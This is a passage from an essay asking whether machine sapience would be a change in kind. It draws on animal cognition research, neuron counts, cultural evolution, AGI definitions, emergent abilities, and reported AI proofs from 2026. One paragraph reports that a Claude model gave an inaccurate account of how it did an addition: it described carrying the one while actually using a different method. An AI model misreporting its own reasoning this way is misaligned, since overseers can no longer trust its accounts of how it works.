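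The systems of 2026 may also be the wrong ones to test. They learnt from human mathematics, so it would not be surprising if people could understand their ideas. That would be little evidence that people could understand a much more intelligent mind.

Mathematicians could also fall permanently behind without meeting an idea they could not understand. If each of the 372 results took four experts a month, the whole release would take 124 years of expert work, and Aaronson already wonders whether anyone will ever have time to digest it all. Evidence of a change of kind would require an idea that one machine could explain to others, allowing them to solve problems they could not solve before. Talented people would also have to study the idea for decades, with those machines as teachers, and never become able to use it. Even then, Deutsch could say that the idea was just too large for human memory.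 He would have to show that people with more memory and the same way of thinking could use it.

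## From ape to human: the one known appearance of sapience

Sapience is known to have appeared only once, in the line of apes that split from the ancestors of chimpanzees about six or seven million years ago. On the further-change view, this step is a model for a later one, from people to something above them, while on the threshold view it is the only step of its kind. Both views assume that the step was sharp and happened inside individual brains, but researchers dispute both assumptions.

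### Degree or kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called the difference between human and animal minds immense but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was larger than the one between an ape and a person, and that countless gradations filled the larger gap. According to *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin’s-Mistake Debate*, he also held that the human mind could not be a product of natural selection if animal minds were discontinuous with ours.

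Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, rejected that inference. They accepted that human minds evolved by ordinary small steps but argued that these minds now do something no other living animal's mind does. Many animals notice perceptible relations, such as one object being bigger than another, but on this account only people reason about relations between relations. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse, because the child compares the roles the things play.

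The usual test for animals is a matching game. The experimenter shows a pair of identical objects, AA, and rewards the animal for choosing BB over CD. If the sample is a mixed pair, EF, the right choice is GH and not JJ. Several species of ape have passed it, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more objects in each display. Penn and colleagues think an animal can pass without any idea of sameness, just by judging how much variety a display contains. One measure of variety is entropy:

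H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is each type of item's share of the display. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. Two different icons have an entropy of only 1, which is much easier to confuse with 0. Joël Fagot and colleagues used displays of 16 icons to teach the game to two baboons and two people, then cut the samples to two icons. This made little difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched but fell to chance when they differed, as we would expect if they were judging variety.

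Other baboons had learnt to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge with 80% accuracy whether two new objects belonged to the same category. A person who understood "same" in the first task would presumably have needed very few.

The best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy comes from Sarah, a chimpanzee trained to use plastic tokens as words. In 1981 researchers reported that she judged a key to go with a padlock in the same way that a can opener goes with a tin can. She also solved analogies made of geometric shapes, but later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of color and shape as the same as a change of size and fill. Nobody has repeated the padlock result, with Sarah or any other animal.

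Several of the many commentaries the journal printed offer evidence that the gap is less clear-cut than this. Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming reported that rhesus monkeys could tell same from different even with only two items on display, yet failed the matching game over thousands of trials. If judging variety were enough to win, the monkeys should have succeeded. Chimpanzees do succeed, so there seems to be a step between monkeys and apes as well.

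Teaching also matters a great deal. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie pointed to five chimpanzees who played the game with pairs. Only the four who had already learnt tokens for numbers or for "same" and "different" passed. Three-year-old children choose at random in the same game but do much better if the experimenter names the relation, using a word such as "double". Gentner and Christie concluded that people are born with the potential for this kind of reasoning but need language to realize it.

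Valerie Kuhlmeier and colleagues let chimpanzees watch someone hide a tiny can of soda in a scale model, then sent the chimpanzees to find the real can in the full-sized space. Six of seven beat chance when the hiding places looked different, but only two did when they looked alike and position was the only clue. Three-year-old children also fail this harder version, but succeed by about five. Elizabeth Hallinan and Kuhlmeier took this to mean that apes are on the same continuum as children but stop earlier. Penn and colleagues objected that the four hiding places never moved, so the two successful chimpanzees could have learnt by rote which place in the model matched which place in the full-sized space.

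Some of the disagreement is about what "discontinuity" means. Thomas Suddendorf argued that the gap looks wide because our closest relatives are extinct. It would have been much smaller when our ancestors shared the planet with Neanderthals and other human species, as they did until fairly recently. In their reply, Penn and colleagues agreed that there would be no significant discontinuity if every creature that ever lived were still alive. They meant only that there is a large gap between people and all other living species.

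That is a weaker claim than saying the change was one of kind, which depends on whether the old ability could have produced the new one with unlimited time. Gordon Burghardt, drawing on the philosopher Mortimer Adler, distinguished two types of difference. Some only seem to be differences of kind because the intermediate cases are missing. Others arise when an underlying quantity passes a certain point and something new appears, as when water freezes. Burghardt thought Penn and colleagues had the second type in mind. Their experiments can't show this, because they compare the two ends of a series whose intermediate species are extinct.

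The evidence supports a large gap between what living adult humans and other animals can do, and training has not yet brought any animal across it. But language, which people learn from one another, seems to explain part of the gap, and researchers still disagree about animals' abilities. *Relational reasoning in wild bumblebees revisited* (Martin-Ordas, 2023) reports that bees in a spatial task matched by object rather than by relation when the objects were far apart. This is evidence against one theory, that a special readiness to compare objects makes human abstract thought unique, but it does not show that bees can make analogies.

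### Three times as many neurons

The main finding of the past two decades is that the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain, only larger. It appears to have no organ that apes lack, which makes the threshold of sapience harder to locate. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues developed a way of counting neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, staining the ones that come from neurons and counting samples. In 2009 her group reported an average of about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), her group found that the human brain stands out among primates only in its total number of neurons. Its mass, and the division of neurons between its parts, are what one would expect of a primate with that many.

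| | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cerebral cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 8 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| African elephant | over 250 | 5.6 |

The whole-brain figures for apes come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the cortical figures for apes and elephants come from *The elephant brain in numbers*. The ape figures are estimates, not full counts. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which helps control movement, so researchers who think neuron counts matter usually look at the cortex.

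The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it rests on the brains of four men, as Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. Their counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, which gives a standard error of about 4 billion. With only four brains, the 95 per cent margin is 3.18 standard errors, or about 13 billion, so the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study Goriely could find used five elderly women and gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. Brain weight did not predict neuron count in that study. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had about 63 billion.

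The comparison with apes still holds, since even 61 billion neurons is more than twice the chimpanzee estimate. It is less clear that the number of neurons explains the difference in ability. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the view that our superior abilities may simply come from having more neurons than any other primate. But *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) calls the evidence that neuron counts drive cognitive performance ambiguous, even among primates. Whales may also be a counterexample, though estimates of their neuron counts conflict. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the cortex of whales and elephants at 6 to 11 billion neurons, below the human 12 to 16 billion. But in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated about 37 billion for the long-finned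 pilot whale. If they are right, this whale has twice as many cortical neurons as a person, yet as far as anyone can tell it does not create explanations.

Supporters of the further-change view like the scaling result because it seems to show that more of the same can produce something new. Evolution roughly tripled the number of neurons in an ape's brain and produced a creature that can do physics, so tripling it again might produce a creature that does something we have no word for. Supporters of the threshold view can accept the same numbers. They can argue that even a small increase makes a great difference if it crosses the threshold, and that a much larger increase beyond that point adds nothing comparable. We cannot tell from the neuron counts whether minds work this way or whether there is another threshold beyond the first.

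Variation among people provides a small test. The nine brains in the two studies had between about 62 and 95 billion neurons, and all came from people without cognitive impairment. If the counts are right, some people have about 50% more neurons than others, yet nobody would suspect that they have a different kind of mind. This fits the threshold view a little better, but a 50% difference is weak evidence about the effect of a threefold one, and part of the range may come from differences between the two laboratories' methods.

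Penn and colleagues concluded that the human ability to reason about roles was unlikely to be a by-product of a bigger brain alone. To think that John loves Mary, a mind has to keep track of who loves and who is loved, and recognize the same two roles when Mary loves John. Their argument draws on LISA, a computer model Holyoak had helped build, which does this with a network of simple units but needed an extra system on top of the basic network. Later work weakens this argument. In 2023 Holyoak, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3, a large network with no special machinery for analogies, matched or beat college students on most of a set of analogy problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then showed that its scores fell sharply when the problems used an unfamiliar alphabet, while people's scores held up. Even so, a general-purpose network had acquired much of the ability through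 size and training. That training included an enormous amount of human writing, which no ape has had.

### The long delay

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for 96 per cent of our species' history there were no farms, and for more than 99 per cent there was nothing like modern science. Earlier human species made hand axes of much the same design for over a million years. If the arrival of sapience was the most radical change in the history of minds, its large effects took a very long time to appear.

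Deutsch dates sapience to before our species, since earlier humans made clothes and campfires. These skills were not in their genes, so each generation had to learn them by imitation. He argues that nobody can imitate a new and complicated activity without working out what each part is for. Someone watching a neighbor cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess that the neighbor wants a fire. So these people were already guessing at explanations and correcting their guesses, which is what he means by thinking.

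Deutsch then asks why prehistoric people invented so little. He rejects the usual explanation that evolution favored bigger brains because clever people invented useful things, since in a typical generation there were no inventions to benefit from. If a group's tools improved once every 5,000 years, only one generation in about 200 would have seen an improvement, and natural selection can't favor an ability for benefits that hardly anyone receives. He concludes that it favored people who copied their culture faithfully, and that the ability to invent arose as an unused by-product. The cultures that people copied most faithfully also lasted longest, and faithful copying required suppressing new ideas. He thinks prehistoric societies trained children so harshly that, as adults, they could no longer want to improve anything.

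The first half of this argument is persuasive. If it is right, a mind can be new in kind and change almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. The second half is harder to accept, because the suppression would have had to work for that long in nearly every band of people on several continents, even though any band that relaxed it could have got better weapons than its neighbors. Ethnographers who have lived with foraging peoples often describe children with a lot of freedom and little punishment. Modern foragers are not prehistoric people, but they are some of the best evidence we have, and their societies don't much resemble the ones in his account.

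### Knowledge that builds up

The delay also has a less sinister explanation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet because each generation adds to what it learnt from the last, and that individuals are not especially good at working things out for themselves. His examples include the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers copied the local Yandruwandha people, who lived partly on a fern called nardoo, but skipped some of the preparation that makes it safe to eat. Burke and Wills died, and the one survivor of their party lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had human brains and plenty of motivation, but lacked instructions that had taken many generations to develop.

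Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a related idea in 2007 by giving the same problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but they were right roughly twice as often on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. R. Allen Gardner, another of the commentators, objected that the experimenters were in full view and may have given cues. He recalled Basso, a chimpanzee in the Frankfurt zoo who seemed to do arithmetic but was picking whichever card her keeper glanced at. When the keeper thought of a wrong answer, Basso picked that one. Unintended cues could have helped the children more than the apes, though it would be odd if they helped only on social problems.

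Henrich also has a simple model of why sociable people can beat clever ones. Imagine a tribe of Geniuses, each of whom has a 1 in 10 chance of inventing some useful thing in a lifetime, and a tribe of Butterflies, whose chance is 1 in 1,000. A Genius has one friend to learn from and a Butterfly has ten. Anyone who has a friend with the invention has a 50 per cent chance of picking it up from that friend. If p is the share of the tribe that ends up with the invention, then for the Geniuses:

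p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p

This gives a p of about 18 per cent. The same calculation with ten friends gives 99.9 per cent for the Butterflies, though each Butterfly is a hundred times less inventive.

The cause is a threshold in how knowledge spreads: each person who has an invention must pass it on to more than one other, on average. While an invention is rare, each Butterfly who has it passes it on to about five others, so it spreads through the tribe. Each Genius passes it on to fewer than one other, so it keeps dying out and somebody has to invent it again. A slight improvement in teaching, from 0.9 learners per person to 1.1, could start knowledge accumulating in a population where it never had before, without giving any single brain a new kind of ability. Skills that are harder to teach would cross the threshold later, so the process could look like a long series of small advances.

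This would explain the delay fairly well. Prehistoric people lived in small, scattered groups, where a skill could vanish when the few who knew it died. Deutsch denies that population has ever been the main factor, and cites ancient Athens, which made far more progress than much larger societies. But Athens had writing and traded all round the Mediterranean, so Athenians may have had more people to learn from than the city's own population.

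If Henrich is right that useful knowledge was already building up, people with more room to store it would have had more children, and brains would have grown over generations as a result. Deutsch also thinks that imitation drove the evolution of a larger memory. In that case, some of the extra neurons came after sapience and did not produce it, so the claim "triple the brain and something new appears" has the order partly backwards.

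The first people to accumulate knowledge started with almost none, whereas a sapient machine would begin with most of what people have ever written, and its copies could pass on new skills perfectly. If most of what separates us from apes is shared knowledge, the size of that difference is a poor guide to how much one more sapient mind would add, whether human, machine or something beyond both.

### What evolution was selecting for

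Forecasters have argued about the same history to work out how suddenly AI will improve. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* sets out the usual case for a sudden jump, which is that in a geologically short time, ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees evolved into a species with language, art and science. Animals have had brains for over 500 million years, and our line split from the chimpanzees' in about the last 1 per cent of that time. Yudkowsky argues from this that the rewards rise sharply as minds improve. Chimpanzees have perhaps a third as many neurons as we do, but have achieved far less than a third of what we have. He also sees no sign that evolution met diminishing returns as brains grew, so he expects minds somewhat better than ours to far surpass us, as we did chimpanzees.

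Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered this in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). Richard Ngo, who quotes the answer at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), named it the changing selection pressures argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution was selecting chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees. Making technology, doing science and accumulating culture had little to do with it.
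2. So there may have been simple changes that would have made them far better at these things, and evolution had no particular reason to find them.
3. When such abilities began to pay, in our own ancestors, evolution found the simple changes quickly, and the improvement looked sudden.
4. AI developers want useful abilities from the start, so they will pick up the simple changes as they go, and progress will be smoother.

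On this account, the chimpanzee is a misleading starting point. It is nearly useless at engineering because evolution never selected it for that. Developers would have pushed an AI halfway to human ability towards useful work throughout, so it might be worth a fair fraction of a human worker.

Yudkowsky can reply that evolution never selected people for rocket science either. It selected them for things like making stone tools and outwitting rivals, and the ability also extended to rockets. That is a good point about how general human intelligence is, but it does little to weaken Christiano's argument, which requires only that the relevant selection began late. The two debated the subject again in a long written exchange in 2021 and did not settle it.

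The step from evolution to AI developers is easier to attack. A commenter on Ngo's essay, under the heading *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, thought such changes had obviously existed, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise, and that the real question was whether AI developers would overlook them. Developers sometimes do, at least for a while. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and a language model's score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The model could reason much better than its developers had known. But other researchers discovered this within months, whereas the ape brain stayed as it was for millions of years, so the example supports Christiano's argument about as much as it weakens it.

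Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), gives another argument against the analogy. Some forecasters expect AI training to produce an inner learner that improves far faster than the training itself, as human culture developed far faster than genes evolved. Pope argues that culture had such a dramatic effect because, before it, nearly everything an animal learnt was lost when it died, and only its genes were passed on. Culture let people pass on a huge amount of knowledge that would otherwise have been lost. AI developers don't discard what their models learn in this way, so a machine couldn't make a similar gain by ending such a loss. This fits well with Henrich's account, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump from some other cause.

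All of these arguments are about how fast and how smoothly ability grows. That does not settle whether a change brings a new kind of mind, because developers could reach one through many small improvements.

### One lineage

Neanderthals are probably not a fully independent second case. They made glue from birch bark, which takes careful heating, and had brains as large as ours, but they shared an ancestor with us well under a million years ago and later interbred with us. They probably inherited much of whatever made them clever from the same source as we did. More distant relatives, such as crows, dolphins and octopuses, also have impressive abilities. Louis Herman and colleagues trained pairs of dolphins to respond to two signals in a row, one meaning "together" and the other "invent something". In a formal test, one pair produced 79 different synchronized actions, 23 of which no trainer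 had taught them to do on a signal. But none of these animals has built up anything like human knowledge. We would learn a lot from other lineages that had reached sapience, especially if some had gone further than we have.

The single known success also can't show how likely sapience was to evolve, and more careful research can't remove this problem. Only a sapient species can ask how sapience arose, so whoever asks will find at least one success in their own past. We would find one whether sapience required fifty rare mutations at once or usually evolves in sociable apes with free hands.

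The case is even weaker evidence in the dispute between the threshold view and the further-change view. Both predict that apes could become people and that the result would be a change of kind, so someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely has no reason to favor either after seeing this happen. They differ only about what happens above the human level, where evolution has given us no examples. The history could have refuted only the gradual view, by showing a leap with no intermediate stages. The fossil record shows many intermediate stages in bones and tools, though we can't tell from these what their owners understood.

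Bostrom has suggested that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization, since we started one as soon as we were able to and filled the niche. If so, we can't infer from our own intelligence how much higher intelligence can go. But people seem to have had the brains for science for at least tens of thousands of years before they had any science, which complicates this account because it left time for some further evolution. Either evolution no longer favored greater intelligence during that time, or it did and the gains were modest.

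## Whether there is a first sapient machine

Nobody can say which of our ancestors was the first sapient one, because only their bones and tools survive. The first sapient machine ought to be easier to date, because developers keep copies of old models and can ask the same questions of versions built a few months apart. If sapience arrives in a single step, developers should be able to find two consecutive versions of which only the later is sapient. If it arrives gradually, no such pair exists, and it makes little sense to ask whether the first sapient machine is a bigger change than its successors.

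### Many scales

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence is a bundle of abilities, each with its own scale. He doubts that anyone could rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at most of what people do well. Kelly expects machines to be better than us on some scales and worse on others, so no machine would be the first to reach the human level.

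Even with many scales, a machine that beat people on all of them would be more capable, however we weighed them. Kelly replies that no single machine will do this, because engineers have to make trade-offs and a general-purpose device always loses to specialized ones. This was easier to believe in 2017 than it is now. The same general-purpose models write software, translate and prove theorems, and they have largely overtaken the specialized programs of that time in these fields. Dedicated chess engines still play better chess, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that a model with internet access can download and run one.

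Kelly's picture also fits people less well than it fits animals. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to the research on g. Still, a common factor among people doesn't guarantee one across all minds, so a machine's abilities may not correlate the way ours do.

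Someone who holds the threshold view can accept most of this, because sapience in their sense is a particular ability rather than a high score. Kelly denies that people have any such general ability. He says evolution shaped the human mind for survival on this planet, so it is one very specific type among many. He is right about the mind's origins, but we can't infer from them how general it is, because evolution also shaped our hands for survival and we can use them to play the piano.

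### An event nobody could observe

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because everyone would know when a bomb had exploded and it would matter at once. They think AGI will have neither property. They sort definitions of it into three types and find a fault in each:

- Some are about effects, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. This depends on what people let the system do. If nobody allows an AI to run medical trials on patients, it cannot replace a medical researcher, however capable it is.
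- Some are about what goes on inside the system, such as whether it really understands causes. These are very hard to apply, because nobody can observe understanding directly.
- Most are about performance on tests, which developers can learn to beat without making the system useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is mainly about consequences. They argue that new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, so no announcement of AGI would give a business or a government a reason to act. They may be right, but this concerns a different sense of "radical". The definitions that matter for sapience concern what goes on inside the machine, and Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because they are interested in effects. Their objection to these definitions is the weakest of the three, because something can begin at a particular moment even if no one can say when, as an infection does.

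Events have supported them on the practical point. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI once let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter essay by natlikethat, reports that the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. With billions of dollars at stake, they evidently preferred a set date to a definition of AGI.

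People who think AGI has arrived define it differently. *The Bridge to AGI*, by pontifexaaman, describes an interview in which Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI." The interviewer had defined it as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang almost immediately added that many people use such products for a couple of months and then stop. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a more careful case in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that we should not require a machine to be good at everything, since no person is, and that current models already meet the standard we use to credit one another with general intelligence.

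In 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said of OpenAI's o3 model that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. In July 2026, he told an audience at Google DeepMind that strong AI is "a continuum rather than a discrete point" (Cowen 2026, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*). The two remarks are compatible, since a person can be sure that a system is AGI without knowing exactly when AI crossed that threshold.

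### A score out of a hundred

People have long proposed tests for machine intelligence. In 1970, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Language models can now discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but they cannot grease a car because they have no hands. Minsky's list turned out to contain several separate achievements, though it may have looked like one.

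*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores each ability separately. It defines AGI as AI that thinks at least as broadly and skillfully as a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper adapts the tests psychologists use on people, following a standard theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities. It uses ten of these abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

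| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points in about two years, but none of them were for storing memories. It got full marks in mathematics, but that part of the battery covers only arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus at the level of an educated adult, so a model that could prove a famous conjecture would score no higher. GPT-5 is also several generations old, so its total is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

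Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 per cent on speed and nothing on storing memories would still get nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. This is a fair criticism of the battery as a measure of AGI, but as a measure of sapience the battery may be too strict. After a brain operation in 1953, Henry Molaison (patient H.M.) could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He would have done very badly on memory storage, but he could hold a conversation, reason and do crosswords. Similarly, a deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing without understanding anything less well.

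The total therefore doesn't help much in identifying a first sapient machine, because a machine would presumably score 99 before 100, and the last point might be for keeping time to music.

### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a machine has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the result. The machine's chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the 50th power. Improving that accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of success from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. Someone who saw only the finished work would think the machine had suddenly learnt to do the job.

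| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

The jump comes later for longer tasks, so an observer who cares about 50-step tasks will date the machine's arrival earlier than one who cares about 500-step tasks, but neither will have found a change in kind. Given a way to check the result, the less accurate machine would also finish the 50-step task, after about 194 tries on average.

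Researchers have argued about such jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of "emergent abilities", which larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. On a set of problems that included adding three-digit numbers, for instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply when the model reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nobody could have predicted this rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

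Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the apparent cases involved two measures that gave no credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for addition, the same kind of model improved smoothly. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsh enough measure.

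Later work found that scoring does not explain every sudden improvement. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On several tests, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, and then they improved. This pattern held even when the researchers used a measure that gave partial credit.

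A small experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) bears more directly on sapience. They trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, showing it only some of the possible sums. It soon got those right and nearly all the others wrong, because it had memorized the answers. Much later in training, it quite abruptly began to get the others right too. The researchers worked out the method it was using, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle, and found that this method had been developing inside the network well before its answers to the other sums improved.

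The shift from memorizing sums to learning the rule for addition passes the test for a change of kind. A network that has only memorized some sums will never get the rest, however long it runs, while one that has the rule can do them all. But the network learned the rule through many tiny adjustments, and for much of that time it had both its memorized answers and a partly formed method, so there was no first network that could add. If sapience arrives this way, the threshold view could be right about kinds of mind even though nobody could ever point to the first sapient machine.

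A slight improvement can also produce another kind of sharp change. Suppose a machine is revising a long argument. If each correction introduces 1.1 new mistakes on average, the mistakes multiply and revising makes the argument worse. If each correction introduces 0.9, each original mistake takes about ten corrections in total to eliminate. The same arithmetic applies to inventions spreading through Henrich's tribes. On Deutsch's account, explaining consists largely of guessing and criticizing, so sapience could plausibly start when a mind begins to remove more errors than it adds. But a mind may reach this point sooner in subjects where mistakes are easier to find. Software can catch a false step in a mathematical proof within seconds, whereas someone with a bad theory of why a marriage failed may never discover that it is wrong.

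### Deutsch's test

Deutsch has said two different things about how people would recognize an AGI. In September 2025 the hosts of *Strange Loop*, a podcast from the company Sana, asked him what would be a sign that one was coming. He answered that the sign would be a theory of what general intelligence is, published in a book or a paper, rather than anything in a machine. A program with the property the theory described would then be an AGI. He found language models useful, and thought he wrote perhaps twice as fast with them, but he said they were going in "almost the opposite" direction.

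Evolution produced people, the only sapient beings we know of, without a theory of anything. Deutsch himself thinks the ability to invent arose as a by-product of selection for faithful copying. Training also builds abilities that nobody designed, as it did in Nanda's network. A theory would help people recognize an AGI, and Deutsch may be right that they cannot write an AGI by hand without one, but a machine might become an AGI before anyone has the theory.

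Deutsch gave the second answer on September 24, 2025, in a public conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose that one. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* gives his reason. He said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning prompts into output.

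Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that solving quantum gravity would not show mastery of a wide range of topics. This is a good objection for anyone who defines AGI by breadth, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. It is weaker against Deutsch, who thinks a system either has a general ability to create explanations or has none, so one clear case would be enough to show that it has the ability.

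The story is the weaker part of the test. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Machines can be just as unreliable. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. The model estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately, but when they asked for its method, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. A model trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs could easily produce a moving account of why it chose quantum gravity, and we would need other evidence to know whether it was true.

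### The results of November 2026

The closest thing to Altman's example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function (the inputs at which it equals zero) all lie on one line. Their positions determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several checkers by the next day.

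Few people expected it. In July 2025, after an AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a mathematician quoted by Willison (2025) wrote that there was obviously no clear prospect of an AI proof of the hypothesis. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date. In August 2026 Claude made progress on a related problem about primes, but according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. The same month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

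This looks like a leap, perhaps partly because the only possible scores are "proved" and "not proved", which is as harsh a scoring rule as any that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. Progress on other problems was steadier. OpenAI's model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry in May and settled a prize problem about fluid flow in September. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie in a strip around Riemann's line, and this result narrows the strip. The step from there to the full proof was still large. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see the October result in his lifetime, and he found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

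Altman's test is hard to apply here because Alpöge and Claude divided the work in such a way that together they come close to meeting its conditions, but neither meets them alone. Proving the hypothesis had been Alpöge's ambition since he was a student, according to PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math's Most Infamous Unsolved Problem*. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he also chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. So he can explain why they took up the problem, but not fully how they solved it.

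Four days later, OpenAI released solutions to two central problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when every limit is a simple sum, such as a budget. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best one is at a corner. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that on a solid with n faces in d dimensions, a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners. An ordinary cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5 per cent. Mathematicians then asked whether the distance was at least always within some polynomial in n and d, a fixed formula built from powers, such as n²d.

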